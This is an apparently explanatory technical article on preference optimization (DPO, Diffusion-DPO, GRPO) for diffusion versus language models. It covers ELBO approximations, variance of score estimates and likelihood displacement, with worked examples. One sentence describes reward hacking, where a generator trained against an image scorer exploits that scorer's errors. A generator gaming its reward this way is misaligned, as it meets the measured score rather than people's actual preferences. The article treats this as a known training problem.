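# Does preference optimization change diffusion models the way it changes language models?

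## How language models and diffusion models are trained on human preferences

Preference optimization is a stage in training generative models such as chatbots and image generators. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to make outputs like the preferred ones more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method of the same name (DPO) for language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Later that year, Wallace and colleagues developed Diffusion-DPO, which adapts the method to diffusion models. These models make an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps.

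Language models and diffusion models work very differently, and most of what researchers believe about preference training comes from language models. Under such training, they have seen language models lose variety, get higher measured scores while their answers get worse, and assign less probability to the answers people preferred. Developers of image generators tend to adopt these expectations along with the method. If the expectations hold for images, developers can use years of research on text, but otherwise they are guarding against the wrong problems and may be missing others. For their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024, since updated), Liu, Shao and colleagues counted papers on Google Scholar in January 2026. Of the studies on alignment (fitting a model to human intentions and preferences) in the two fields, 93.5% concerned large language models and 6.5% diffusion models.

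### Two kinds of generator

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one token at a time, each conditioned on those before. Given a prompt c, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text y with tokens u_1, u_2, …, u_n is therefore a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

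π(y|c) = π(u_1|c) × π(u_2|c, u_1) × … × π(u_n|c, u_1, …, u_(n−1))

If a language model gives the three tokens of a short answer the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability of the answer is exactly their product, 0.09. The same calculation works for a text the model didn't write. One pass through the model gives the probability of each token, and adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log probability of the text. Preference training relies on this because the texts it trains on usually come from a fixed dataset and may not have been generated by the current model.

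A diffusion model offers nothing so convenient. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it as a pair of processes that run in opposite directions. The forward process involves no learning. It takes a clean image x_0 and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

Here t marks the noise level, and the coefficients α_t and σ_t follow a schedule that the developers fix in advance. At low t the image is nearly intact, and at the highest t practically nothing of it remains. The reverse process is the part the network has to learn. For each training image the developers draw a noise level at random, add that much noise, and have the network ε_θ predict the noise from the corrupted image, the noise level and the prompt. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

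L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

A network that can identify the noise in a picture can also remove it. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, so the rough composition appears first and fine detail last.

This procedure never yields the probability of the finished image. Infinitely many noise trajectories end in the same image, and its probability is the total over all of them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this total intractable in *Linear-DPO*, as does the rest of the field. Researchers can compute a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, the ELBO, which reduces to a weighted sum of denoising errors.

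Many recent generators use a closely related method called flow matching, which mixes an image x_0 with noise ε along a straight line, x_t = (1−t)x_0 + tε, and trains the network to predict the velocity ε − x_0 instead of the noise. Its standard sampler uses the predicted velocity to follow a deterministic path from noise to image.

### From comparisons to an objective

Pretraining teaches both kinds of model to imitate their data, including its undesirable parts. Rafailov and colleagues give the example that a language model should know about a misconception held by half of all people, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Image generators have a similar problem. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* that the denoising loss does not directly capture what people care about in a picture, such as composition, texture or faithfulness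 to the prompt.

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples alone, with the same loss as before. These examples show the model what good outputs look like but not what to avoid. Preference data shows both, because each item consists of a prompt c, a preferred sample y_w and a dispreferred sample y_l (w and l for winner and loser). Preference judgments are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, since a person can say which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

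To turn choices into something a model can optimize, nearly all methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every output has a hidden quality score, the reward r(c, y), and that the chance of one output winning depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(c, y_w) − r(c, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises an output's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. The model is crude because it uses one reward function for everybody, so its predictions don't distinguish a split between two groups with opposite tastes from general indifference. It also leaves the absolute level of reward open, since adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a given prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. This second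 property makes DPO possible.

Before DPO, the standard procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fitted a separate network, the reward model, to the recorded choices, and then trained the generator to score highly on it. The generator π_θ was to maximize

E[r(c, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the generator's own outputs. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. KL divergence measures the departure, and the coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for outputs resembling those it was fitted on, so its scores become meaningless if the generator moves too far from them. Without the penalty, the generator may also settle on a few high-reward answers and repeat them.

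### The derivation of DPO

The method just described needs a reward model, sampling during training and a reinforcement learning algorithm that many practitioners find hard to tune. DPO optimizes the same objective with a single classification loss, which can be derived in four steps.

First, the objective has an exact solution. The best possible generator is the reference model with each probability tilted by the exponential of the reward:

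π_r(y|c) = π_ref(y|c) exp(r(c, y)/β) / Z(c)

The normalizer Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π_r, the objective is β log Z(c) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on the generator π_θ, and the second is greatest when π_θ equals π_r, so π_r is the optimum. A small β lets reward dominate, and a large one keeps the solution near the reference. The formula is impractical to calculate directly because Z(c) is a sum over every text the model could write.

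Second, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(c, y) = β log [π_r(y|c) / π_ref(y|c)] + β log Z(c)

Any reward function can thus be read off from the generator that is optimal for it, up to the awkward last term.

Third, we substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards. Both outputs have the same prompt, so β log Z(c) is the same in both rewards and cancels.

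Fourth, replace the unknown optimal generator by the one in training, and choose its parameters so that the recorded choices become as likely as possible. The loss that remains is

L_DPO = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|c)/π_ref(y_w|c)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|c)/π_ref(y_l|c)] )

Each of the two terms inside the bracket is an implicit reward, and their difference is the preference margin. Training starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred sample and lowers that of the dispreferred one, with a weight that is largest where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simplified version without this weight could make a language model degenerate. They tested DPO only on text, in sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.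 It did as well as or better than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

### Where the exact probabilities enter

The first three steps hold for any kind of output y. For an image, the sum in Z(c) becomes an integral, which cancels in the same way. The difference arises only in computing the loss, which requires four log-probabilities for each pair, because both the preferred and the dispreferred sample must be evaluated under the model in training and under the reference model. All four can be computed exactly for a language model, but none can for a diffusion model.

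Diffusion-DPO puts denoising errors in their place. Alibaba's developers print the version for flow matching in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). They add noise to both images at a random level t, let the model predict the velocity for each, and subtract the squared error on the dispreferred image from the squared error on the preferred one. Call the result D_θ for the model in training and D_ref for the reference model. The loss is then

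L = −E log σ( −β (D_θ − D_ref) )

The minus sign before β is needed because a low error here corresponds to a high probability in the earlier loss. The loss therefore falls as the model's denoising improves more, relative to the reference, on the preferred image than on the other one. This is a plausible substitute for making the preferred image more probable, but it measures only how well the network denoises corrupted copies at one noise level. The derivation cannot show whether improving this denoising has the same consequences as raising the image's probability.

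Li and colleagues think that even the shape of the DPO loss is poorly suited to image models. DPO gives a pair less weight once the model ranks it correctly. They argue that this does no harm in text, where the aim is to separate the two answers quickly. But training an image model is regression, where quality comes from many small corrections, so the weight fades too soon. They add that the effective coefficient in Diffusion-DPO, which includes the number of noise levels, can be around 2,500, far higher than is usual in language models, and that earlier work needed learning rates as small as 10^(−8) to keep training stable. Their alternative uses a weight that declines linearly and a reference model that slowly follows the one in training. It beat supervised fine-tuning and earlier variants of Diffusion-DPO on three Stable Diffusion models, which gives their argument some support but doesn't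 prove that their explanation is correct.

### Reward models for images, and training online

DPO trains without a reward model, but image researchers still regularly use reward models to choose training pairs and grade results. Common ones are PickScore, HPS (Human Preference Score) and ImageReward. Each is a network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number, and is trained on people's judgments of generated images. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of prompts, pairs of generated images and users' choices between them, which many Diffusion-DPO experiments also use. These scorers predict human preferences imperfectly, and a generator trained against one may exploit its errors, which is known as reward hacking.

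Comparisons may not be the best training data for such scorers, even though people are commonly thought to judge images more reliably in pairs than on an absolute scale (*Visual Generation in the New Era*, a 2026 survey). Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same vision-language model (a network that reads both images and text) once on pairwise choices and once on scores from 1 to 5, then used each version as the reward in training an image generator. The version trained on scores led to cleaner, more detailed pictures. They attribute this to the fact that a score records how good an image is, while a choice records only which is better. The published evidence consists of side-by-side sample images, and the two groups of annotators followed different instructions, so the result is suggestive at most. If it holds up, it would count against DPO for images as well, since DPO trains only on choices.

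The main alternative to DPO is online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own fresh outputs. The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), first developed for language models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of outputs and a reward model scores them. Each output then receives an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how far a single update can go. Applied to images, GRPO needs the probability of each denoising step but not that of the finished image, which Diffusion-DPO has to approximate. The deterministic sampler used in flow matching doesn't provide these step probabilities, so Flow-GRPO, a version for flow-matching models, adds a little noise at every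 step and corrects the path to compensate. Each step is then a draw from a Gaussian distribution, whose density can be calculated directly. The drawbacks are that the model must generate new images throughout training and that the reward model's errors directly affect the updates. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compares DPO and GRPO on image generation, with HPS and ImageReward among the reward models, and finds that each method has distinct advantages.

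### Preference training in current image generators

Companies use these methods in the image generators they release. Stability AI applied Diffusion-DPO to Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, and several technical reports from the next two years describe a DPO stage. The Qwen-Image team ran DPO on a relatively large scale after supervised fine-tuning and kept GRPO for a small final refinement, because learning from a fixed dataset takes less compute to scale. They generated several images per prompt from different random seeds and had annotators pick the best and the worst. For some prompts they also had a reference picture, which could serve as the preferred sample. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right number, color and position, the model's score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 over the two stages combined. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* does not separate the gain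 from each stage.

Training recipes differ a good deal in what they count as a preference. *Z-Image* (2025), which describes another Alibaba model, reports that choices about beauty or style were too slow to collect. It therefore limited DPO to matters with a right answer: whether the lettering in a picture has the correct characters, and whether the picture shows the requested number of objects. Vision-language models proposed the pairs and people checked them. GRPO was then used to improve realism and aesthetics. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), also from Alibaba, describes using several scoring models to rank the images in each pair. One image was a high-quality picture from a filtered pool, and the other was generated by the fine-tuned model. The filters for the pool included PickScore and HPSv3, a later version of HPS.

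Such pairs differ from those Rafailov and colleagues assumed, in which both samples come from the reference model. When the pairs came from a different model that was unavailable, they recommended first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred samples to reduce the mismatch between the two models. In the Ovis-Image data, the two images in a pair can differ in origin as well as quality, and a model may learn both differences.

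Two of the teams report that plain Diffusion-DPO damaged their models. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) says that the model could satisfy the loss by letting its error on the dispreferred image grow without limit, often until its internal representations collapsed. The developers added the ordinary denoising loss on both images as an anchor, and found that a strong base model needed only a few steps of DPO. The Ovis-Image team shrinks the update from the dispreferred image whenever it conflicts with the update from the preferred one. They report that without this safeguard, the trained models frequently produced images with noise or visible artifacts. These accounts come from large training runs with few controlled comparisons, but both companies had similar problems and changed the loss in response.

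Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 is harder to place in the comparison because it generates images by diffusion inside a network that began as an autoregressive language model. According to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), its developers also used DPO, mainly to reduce distorted structures and artifacts, before several rounds of online training.

Some newer work relies on online training instead. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a preference stage that uses GRPO and a set of reward models. Xu and colleagues report that their full pipeline for this model raised its Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head votes, by 78 points for image generation and 93 for image editing. Models with a DPO stage are still used for comparison, however. In October 2026, *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) used versions of three of them, Qwen-Image, Z-Image and ERNIE-Image, as baselines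 for its own model, and named all three among the open-weight generators that had made image generation more accessible.

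## The evidence lower bound that stands in for likelihood

Diffusion-DPO replaces the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss with denoising errors, and the evidence lower bound (ELBO) links the two. The ELBO never exceeds the image's true log-probability, but the gap between them is as hard to compute as the probability itself.

### The gap between the bound and the likelihood

A diffusion model reaches an image x_0 through a path of increasingly clean versions, x_T, x_(T−1), …, x_1. If the sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, and the probability of a complete path is a product of known factors. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, give the standard identity that relates the probability of the image itself to the ELBO:

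log p_θ(x_0) = ELBO_θ(x_0) + KL( q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0) ‖ p_θ(x_1, …, x_T | x_0) )

The gap between the evidence lower bound and the log-likelihood is the KL divergence between two distributions of paths. The first, q, is the distribution of paths that result from adding noise to the image. The second is the distribution of paths by which the model could have arrived at that image. The gap is zero only if the two distributions are the same, which means the model's denoising exactly reverses the noising.

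Choosing a better q can, in principle, tighten such a bound. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that diffusion models don't use this option because their q is the forward noising process, which has nothing to learn. Only a change in the denoising network can narrow the gap between the bound and the likelihood, and such a change can also widen it.

The ELBO is practical because it splits into one term per noise level, plus two terms for the ends of the path. Each noise-level term compares the model's Gaussian distribution for the next, slightly cleaner image with the correct Gaussian, which requires knowing x_0. If both have the same variance, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. For a network that predicts noise, this is the denoising error times a weight that depends on the noise level.

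### From the DPO loss to four denoising errors

Wallace and colleagues deal with the unknown probability of the image by moving the reward to the whole denoising path. An image's reward is then the average reward of the paths that lead to it. Path probabilities are products, so the implicit reward of a path is a sum over its steps:

β log [p_θ(x_0, …, x_T | c) / p_ref(x_0, …, x_T | c)] = β Σ_t log [p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) / p_ref(x_(t−1) | x_t, c)]

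The initial noise has the same distribution under both models, so it cancels. Every remaining term is a ratio of two Gaussian densities. The loss for a pair is −log σ of the average difference between the preferred image's path reward and the dispreferred image's. Liu and colleagues explain that this average is over the paths by which the model being trained would have produced the two images.

The average is inside the log-sigmoid, so evaluating the loss even once would require many complete paths. Because −log σ is convex, the average of its outputs is never smaller than its output at the average, by Jensen's inequality. Computing the loss at each noise level separately and then averaging therefore gives an upper bound on the original loss. Training can then use one randomly chosen noise level at a time. The sum over T steps becomes T times a randomly chosen term, which is why the final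 loss contains a factor of T.

Sampling the noisy images is still a problem. To draw one of the model's own paths to a given image, a developer would have to run the generator until it happened to produce exactly that image. Wallace and colleagues instead use the forward noising process, which can bring a clean image to any noise level in a single step. D3PO, a related method, takes the noisy images from the model's own reverse process.

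What remains is an average of log-ratios over the next, slightly cleaner image. This average is a difference between two KL divergences, one for the reference model and one for the model in training. Since all the distributions are Gaussian with equal variance, each divergence reduces to a denoising error. Write e for the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² between the correct target y and a network's prediction ŷ, with superscripts w and l for the preferred and dispreferred image. Li and colleagues give the result in a form that covers both diffusion and flow matching:

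L = −E log σ( −β T λ(t) [ (e_θ^w − e_ref^w) − (e_θ^l − e_ref^l) ] )

The target is the noise for a diffusion model and the velocity for a flow-matching model. The factor λ(t) is the weight of the noise level. Flow matching needs one more step in the derivation. As in Flow-GRPO, a random sampler takes the place of the deterministic one, with the same distribution of images at every noise level, and the rest of the argument applies unchanged. If g(t) sets the amount of noise this sampler adds, the weight for flow matching is

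λ(t) = [1 / (2g²(t))] × [1 + g²(t)(1−t) / (2t)]²

Li and colleagues switch to the forward process and then apply Jensen's inequality, while Liu and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality first. Both arrive at the same loss, but it isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original one, because switching to the forward process can raise or lower the value.

Suppose the reference model's average squared error per element is 0.1000 on noisy copies of both the preferred and dispreferred images, while the trained network's error is 0.0998 on the preferred image and 0.1001 on the dispreferred one. The bracket is then −0.0002 − 0.0001 = −0.0003. With an effective coefficient βTλ of 2,500, the argument of the sigmoid is 0.75 and the loss is about 0.39, down from 0.69 at the start of training. Changes of 0.2% and 0.1% in the denoising error therefore reduce the loss by almost half.

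The coefficient of 2,500 is much larger than those used for language models, partly because errors are averaged over the numbers in the image instead of summed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed image of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so with summed errors a coefficient of about 0.15 would give the same 0.75. Developers tend to treat the whole product as a single setting. *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* (2025), which applies the same four-error loss to models that generate protein shapes, merges the preference coefficient and T into one number.

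### Four approximations

The loss differs from true DPO in four ways, and they have different remedies.

The switch to the forward process is what puts the ELBO in the place of the likelihood. Averaged over forward noising paths, the log-ratio of a path's probabilities equals ELBO_θ(x_0) − ELBO_ref(x_0) exactly. The true log-ratio of the image's probabilities also includes the difference between the two models' gaps. Since the loss subtracts the dispreferred image's ratio from the preferred one's, the error in the preference margin is

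β × [ (change in the gap on the dispreferred image) − (change in the gap on the preferred image) ]

where each change is relative to the reference model, and a positive value means that the ELBO overstates the margin. A large gap therefore does no harm as long as training leaves it alone. If training does change it, drawing more noise samples doesn't help, because even a perfectly estimated ELBO has the same error.

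Jensen's inequality changes what the loss rewards. If the model's margin for a pair is 2 at a low noise level and −1 at a high one, the average margin is 0.5, and true DPO gives a loss of 0.47. The Jensen version instead averages the losses at the two levels, 0.13 and 1.31, to get 0.72, which is worse than the 0.69 of an untrained model. Training on this version therefore pushes the network to favor the preferred image at every noise level, including levels that have little to do with why a person preferred it. Someone may choose a picture for its composition, which forms early in sampling, even though its fine detail is worse. Liu and colleagues count the assumption of constant preferences across denoising steps as a key limitation of the basic method and describe several later methods that give each step its own preference signal.

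Developers also usually replace the weight λ(t) with a constant, which is a large change. For the straight-line path of flow matching, the forward process has the noise coefficient g² = 2t/(1−t), and λ(t) simplifies to (1−t)/t. At t = 0.1, where the image is nearly clean, the weight is 9. At t = 0.9 it is about 0.11, or 81 times smaller. A constant weight therefore shifts training away from barely visible detail and toward layout. This may well suit human preferences better, but the weighted sum of errors is then no longer the ELBO of the image, which further weakens its link to the likelihood.

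Finally, training estimates the loss from very few noise levels, usually one per pair. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) treats the expected improvement in denoising error over the reference model, across all noise levels, as an approximation of the log-ratio, and the improvement at one random noise level as a single noisy contribution to it. A developer can reduce the resulting error by using more computation.

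Diffusion-DPO uses Jensen's inequality to move the average over noise levels outside the log-sigmoid, and it trains on the resulting bound. A single sampled noise level gives an unbiased estimate of this bound, so sampling noise makes the updates erratic but not wrong on average. The same draw gives a biased estimate of the original loss, which keeps the average inside the sigmoid. This bias is easy to confuse with the gap from Jensen's inequality because both come from the curvature of the log-sigmoid. With either target, averaging several noise levels inside the sigmoid brings training closer to the original loss.

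### How sampling noise affects the loss

The most careful analysis of this noise is in *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which applies DPO to LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model starts from a fully masked text and fills in tokens over several steps, in any order. To estimate an answer's ELBO, Zhu and colleagues hide a random number l of its L tokens, add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden tokens, and multiply the sum by L/l. If 25 of 100 tokens are hidden, they multiply by 4. The average of this estimate over all values of l and all choices of hidden tokens is exactly the ELBO. The factor L/l serves as the noise-level weight, and because Zhu and colleagues keep it, their loss is closer to the likelihood than the loss usually used for image models.

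They then put ELBOs in the four places of the DPO loss. The argument of the sigmoid, which they call the preference score, is

s = β [ELBO_θ(y_w) − ELBO_ref(y_w)] − β [ELBO_θ(y_l) − ELBO_ref(y_l)]

Training uses only an estimate of s. The estimate is right on average, but the loss computed from it is not. Suppose the true score of a pair is 0, so log σ(s) is −0.69. If the estimate is +2 half of the time and −2 the other half, log σ is −0.13 or −2.13, with a mean of −1.13. The estimates still average 0, but the noise raises the average loss by 0.43, because underestimating s raises the loss more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

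Lemma 1 of their analysis separates the error in the estimated loss into bias and variance. The bias is the average difference between log σ of the estimated score and log σ of the exact one. The variance has two parts, both divided by the number of pairs in a batch. One comes from differences between preference pairs and exists in any form of DPO. The other comes from the random choice of noise levels and masks. An autoregressive model computes its log-probabilities exactly, so it has neither the bias nor this second part of the variance.

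Theorem 1 bounds the two additional errors by the variance of the estimated score:

- bias ≤ the average over pairs of √(variance of the score)
- added variance ≤ 4 × the average over pairs of the variance of the score

The proof uses the fact that the slope of log σ never exceeds 1, so an error in the score can't produce a larger error in the loss. The bounds are loose. In the example above, the variance of the score is 4, so the theorem allows a bias of 2 and an added variance of 16, while the actual values are 0.43 and 1. Even so, the theorem shows that developers can control both errors by reducing one quantity, the variance of the score.

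Zhu and colleagues reduce the variance of the ELBO estimates in three ways. The simplest is to use more samples for each ELBO, since the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. They also use a different noise level for each sample, with one masked copy of the text per level, because extra masks at the same level reduce only the variance from the choice of tokens to hide, not the variance from the choice of noise level. Lastly, they use the same noise levels and masks for the trained model and the reference model, which they call antithetic sampling. The two models are similar, so a mask that makes the text hard for one to complete usually makes it hard for the other, and most of the sampling error cancels when one ELBO is subtracted from the other. None of the three methods biases the estimated score.

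They measured the variance of the score, and the variance that sampling adds to the gradient, under six settings:

| Noise levels per ELBO | Masks per noise level | Same draws for both models | Variance of the score | Added variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 4 | yes | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 |
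| 4 | 1 | no | 2183.7 | 10.6 |

A variance of 44 means that the estimated score is typically off by more than 6, which must be enough to reverse the ranking of many pairs. With eight noise levels, the variance falls to 1.0. In theory, variance falls in proportion to 1/n, which would give 5.5, so the number of samples may not be the only thing that differed between the runs. Eight samples require about eight times the computation of one. Zhu and colleagues consider this acceptable because the whole preference stage takes less than 0.5% as much computation as pretraining.

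Using separate draws for the two models changes the score dramatically, but it made benchmark results only moderately worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate draws may expose the model to more varied patterns in the data. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. The reference model is frozen and contributes no gradient, so its noise affects an update only through the weight of the pair, which always lies between 0 and 1. Very noisy scores make that weight nearly random, but the direction of the update still comes from the trained model alone. The gradient, which is what changes the model, is therefore much less noisy than the score.

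Diffusion-DPO for images uses the same noisy copy of an image for the trained model and the reference model, and the same noise level for both images in a pair. Without the shared copies it would hardly work. The error differences in the worked example were only 0.0001 and 0.0002. If the reference model's error came from a different draw and was 0.11 instead of 0.10, that alone would shift the argument of the sigmoid by 25. The usual implementation for images still uses only one noise level per pair, which corresponds to the top row of the table. The variances in the table don't apply to image training, though, because they depend on β, the data and the kind of noise.

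### Whether the substitute is harmless

Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 compare the estimated loss with the loss that exact ELBOs would give, but they don't cover the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood. Zhu and colleagues address that gap separately, arguing that the bias of the ELBO is "negligible" for a well-trained model with very small denoising steps. They add that the symmetric form of the DPO loss and the smoothness of the sigmoid help reduce the remaining error, and conclude that the ELBO version is a reliable surrogate for DPO.

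The statement about well-trained models is reasonable in the ideal case. If a network denoises perfectly and the steps are small enough, the model's paths have the same distribution as the noising paths, and the gap closes. Jiang and colleagues also accept this. But real networks only approximate that ideal, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim instead of measuring the gap in LLaDA. They also note that even the bias from sampling is hard to measure in practice, and they illustrate it with a toy example.

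A bigger problem is that the argument assumes the model stays well trained during preference optimization. DPO lowers the ELBO of the dispreferred sample, which for an image model means training it to denoise that image worse. By the identity at the start of this section, the ELBO is the log-probability minus the gap. DPO can therefore lower it by making the sample less probable or by widening the gap, and the loss falls equally in both cases.

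This can happen in a tiny model that Jiang and colleagues use. It writes two tokens, each A or B, starting from two masked positions and filling them in random order. It can produce AA by filling either the left or the right position first. The probability of AA is the average of the two routes' probabilities, while the ELBO is the average of their logarithms. If each route has probability 0.25, both the log-probability and the ELBO are −1.39. If training changes the routes' probabilities to 0.40 and 0.10, the probability of AA is still 0.25, but the ELBO falls to −1.61. With 0.50 and 0.02, the probability rises to 0.26 while the ELBO drops to −2.30. In that last case, a developer who saw only the ELBO would wrongly conclude that the model had become much less likely to write AA.

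Jiang and colleagues call the general problem double drift. First the ELBO drifts away from the log-probability, and then the updates drift away from the direction that would improve the model. When the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability is zero, it is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the ELBO has the same gradient as the log-probability. Jiang and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the error in the average update grows no faster than the square root of the average gap. This supports Zhu and colleagues for short training runs that start from a good model. But because of the square root, a gap a hundred times smaller reduces the permitted error only tenfold.

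Their experiments concern online reinforcement learning. In the two-token model, where they could calculate the gap exactly, they tracked it over 1,500 updates. The gap grew substantially with FPO, which uses the ELBO in place of the log-probability for both good and bad outputs. It grew less, but still considerably, with SPG, which uses an upper bound on the log-probability for outputs that it penalizes. An upper bound is safer for these outputs because a low enough upper bound guarantees a low probability. However, the approximation that makes SPG's bound computable depends on how masking works, so image models can't simply adopt it.

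*DiPOD* addresses this by adding to every update a term that raises the ELBO on the model's own recent outputs. The added term kept the gap small in the two-token model. Jiang and colleagues then tried it on LLaDA with mathematics problems and puzzles. On Countdown, a number puzzle, it raised accuracy from 12.5% to 75.4% with FPO and from 52.0% to 80.1% with SPG. The gains on two sets of mathematics problems were between 0.4 and 2.2 percentage points. For simulated humanoid robots, they tightened the bound only once before training, and the robots tracked the reference motions better.

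These larger tests support the remedy more strongly than the explanation. They show higher rewards, but the gap is known exactly only in the two-token model, and the additional term may help simply by keeping the model close to its own good outputs. The results are also uneven. With SPG, there was a gain on Countdown for outputs of 256 tokens but a loss at 128 and 512. When Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of the term, Countdown accuracy was 55.5% at 0.03, 80.1% at 0.05 and 52.7% at 0.07. On Sudoku, runs tended to settle near 25%, 40% or 100%, so a single run is weak evidence about the method.

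The last part of Zhu and colleagues' argument is the symmetry of the DPO loss, which cancels only changes in the gap that are equal for the preferred and dispreferred samples. But DPO raises the ELBO of the preferred sample, which tends to keep its gap small, and lowers the ELBO of the dispreferred one, which can widen its gap. The errors then add up, making the margin computed from ELBOs larger than the true one. Smoothness doesn't prevent this either, because it keeps the error in the loss no larger than the error in the margin but doesn't limit the error in the margin.

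The objection is sound in principle but unproven for DPO on images. *DiPOD* contains no experiments with image generators or with DPO, which differs from the online methods in training on a fixed set of pairs against a frozen reference model. The runaway error on dispreferred images in ERNIE-Image fits the objection, and the denoising loss that Baidu's developers added as an anchor is close in form to the extra term in *DiPOD*. But the error would also be expected to grow if the dispreferred images were really becoming less probable. When the error rises on any image, preferred or dispreferred, the image may have become less probable or the bound may only have become looser, and denoising errors alone can't distinguish the two.

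## Why the preferred sample can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the two samples of a pair only through the preference margin. If the probabilities of both samples fall, but that of the dispreferred sample falls faster, the margin grows and the loss falls, even though the model has become less likely to produce the output that people chose. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred samples goes down as training reduces the loss.

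Suppose a language model gives each answer in a pair a probability of 0.020 before training. Training might change these to 0.040 for the preferred answer and 0.004 for the other, or to 0.010 and 0.001. The preferred answer ends up ten times as probable as the other in both cases, so the loss is identical. But in the second case, a total probability of 0.029 has moved from the two answers to other texts, and the loss doesn't depend on which texts gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

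Diffusion-DPO also allows both denoising errors to rise, as long as the error on the dispreferred sample rises more. But the evidence for displacement is less direct in diffusion models, because a higher error may reflect a looser ELBO rather than a lower likelihood.

### Similar answers in language models

Researchers had previously attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues found that it happens even when they train a model on a single prompt, which contains a statement and asks for a one-word reply of agreement or disagreement. They repeated each experiment with ten different prompts.

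When OLMo-1B, a small open language model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", its probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

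The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector h, and each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector. The inner product of h and a token's output vector is that token's logit, and the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The difference in log-probability between the preferred and dispreferred tokens equals h·(W₊ − W₋), where W₊ and W₋ are their output vectors. A training step on h therefore moves it along W₊ − W₋. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point toward an unrelated or opposite meaning.

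Three tokens are enough to show this. Let the preferred token have the output vector A = (1, 0), the dispreferred token B = (0.9, 0.5) and a third token C = (0, −3), with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The difference A − B is (0.1, −0.5). Moving h by this amount changes the logits as follows:

- A: 1 × 0.1 + 0 × (−0.5) = +0.10
- B: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.16
- C: 0 × 0.1 + (−3) × (−0.5) = +1.50

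The margin between A and B grows by 0.26, but a token's probability rises only if its logit increases by more than the probability-weighted average. That average is 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 1.50 = 0.276. A's logit increases by only 0.10, so to first order its log-probability falls by about 0.18. This estimate is accurate only for small steps. C's probability grows during the step, so the full step lowers A's log-probability by 0.42. The final probabilities are 0.26 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.53 for C.

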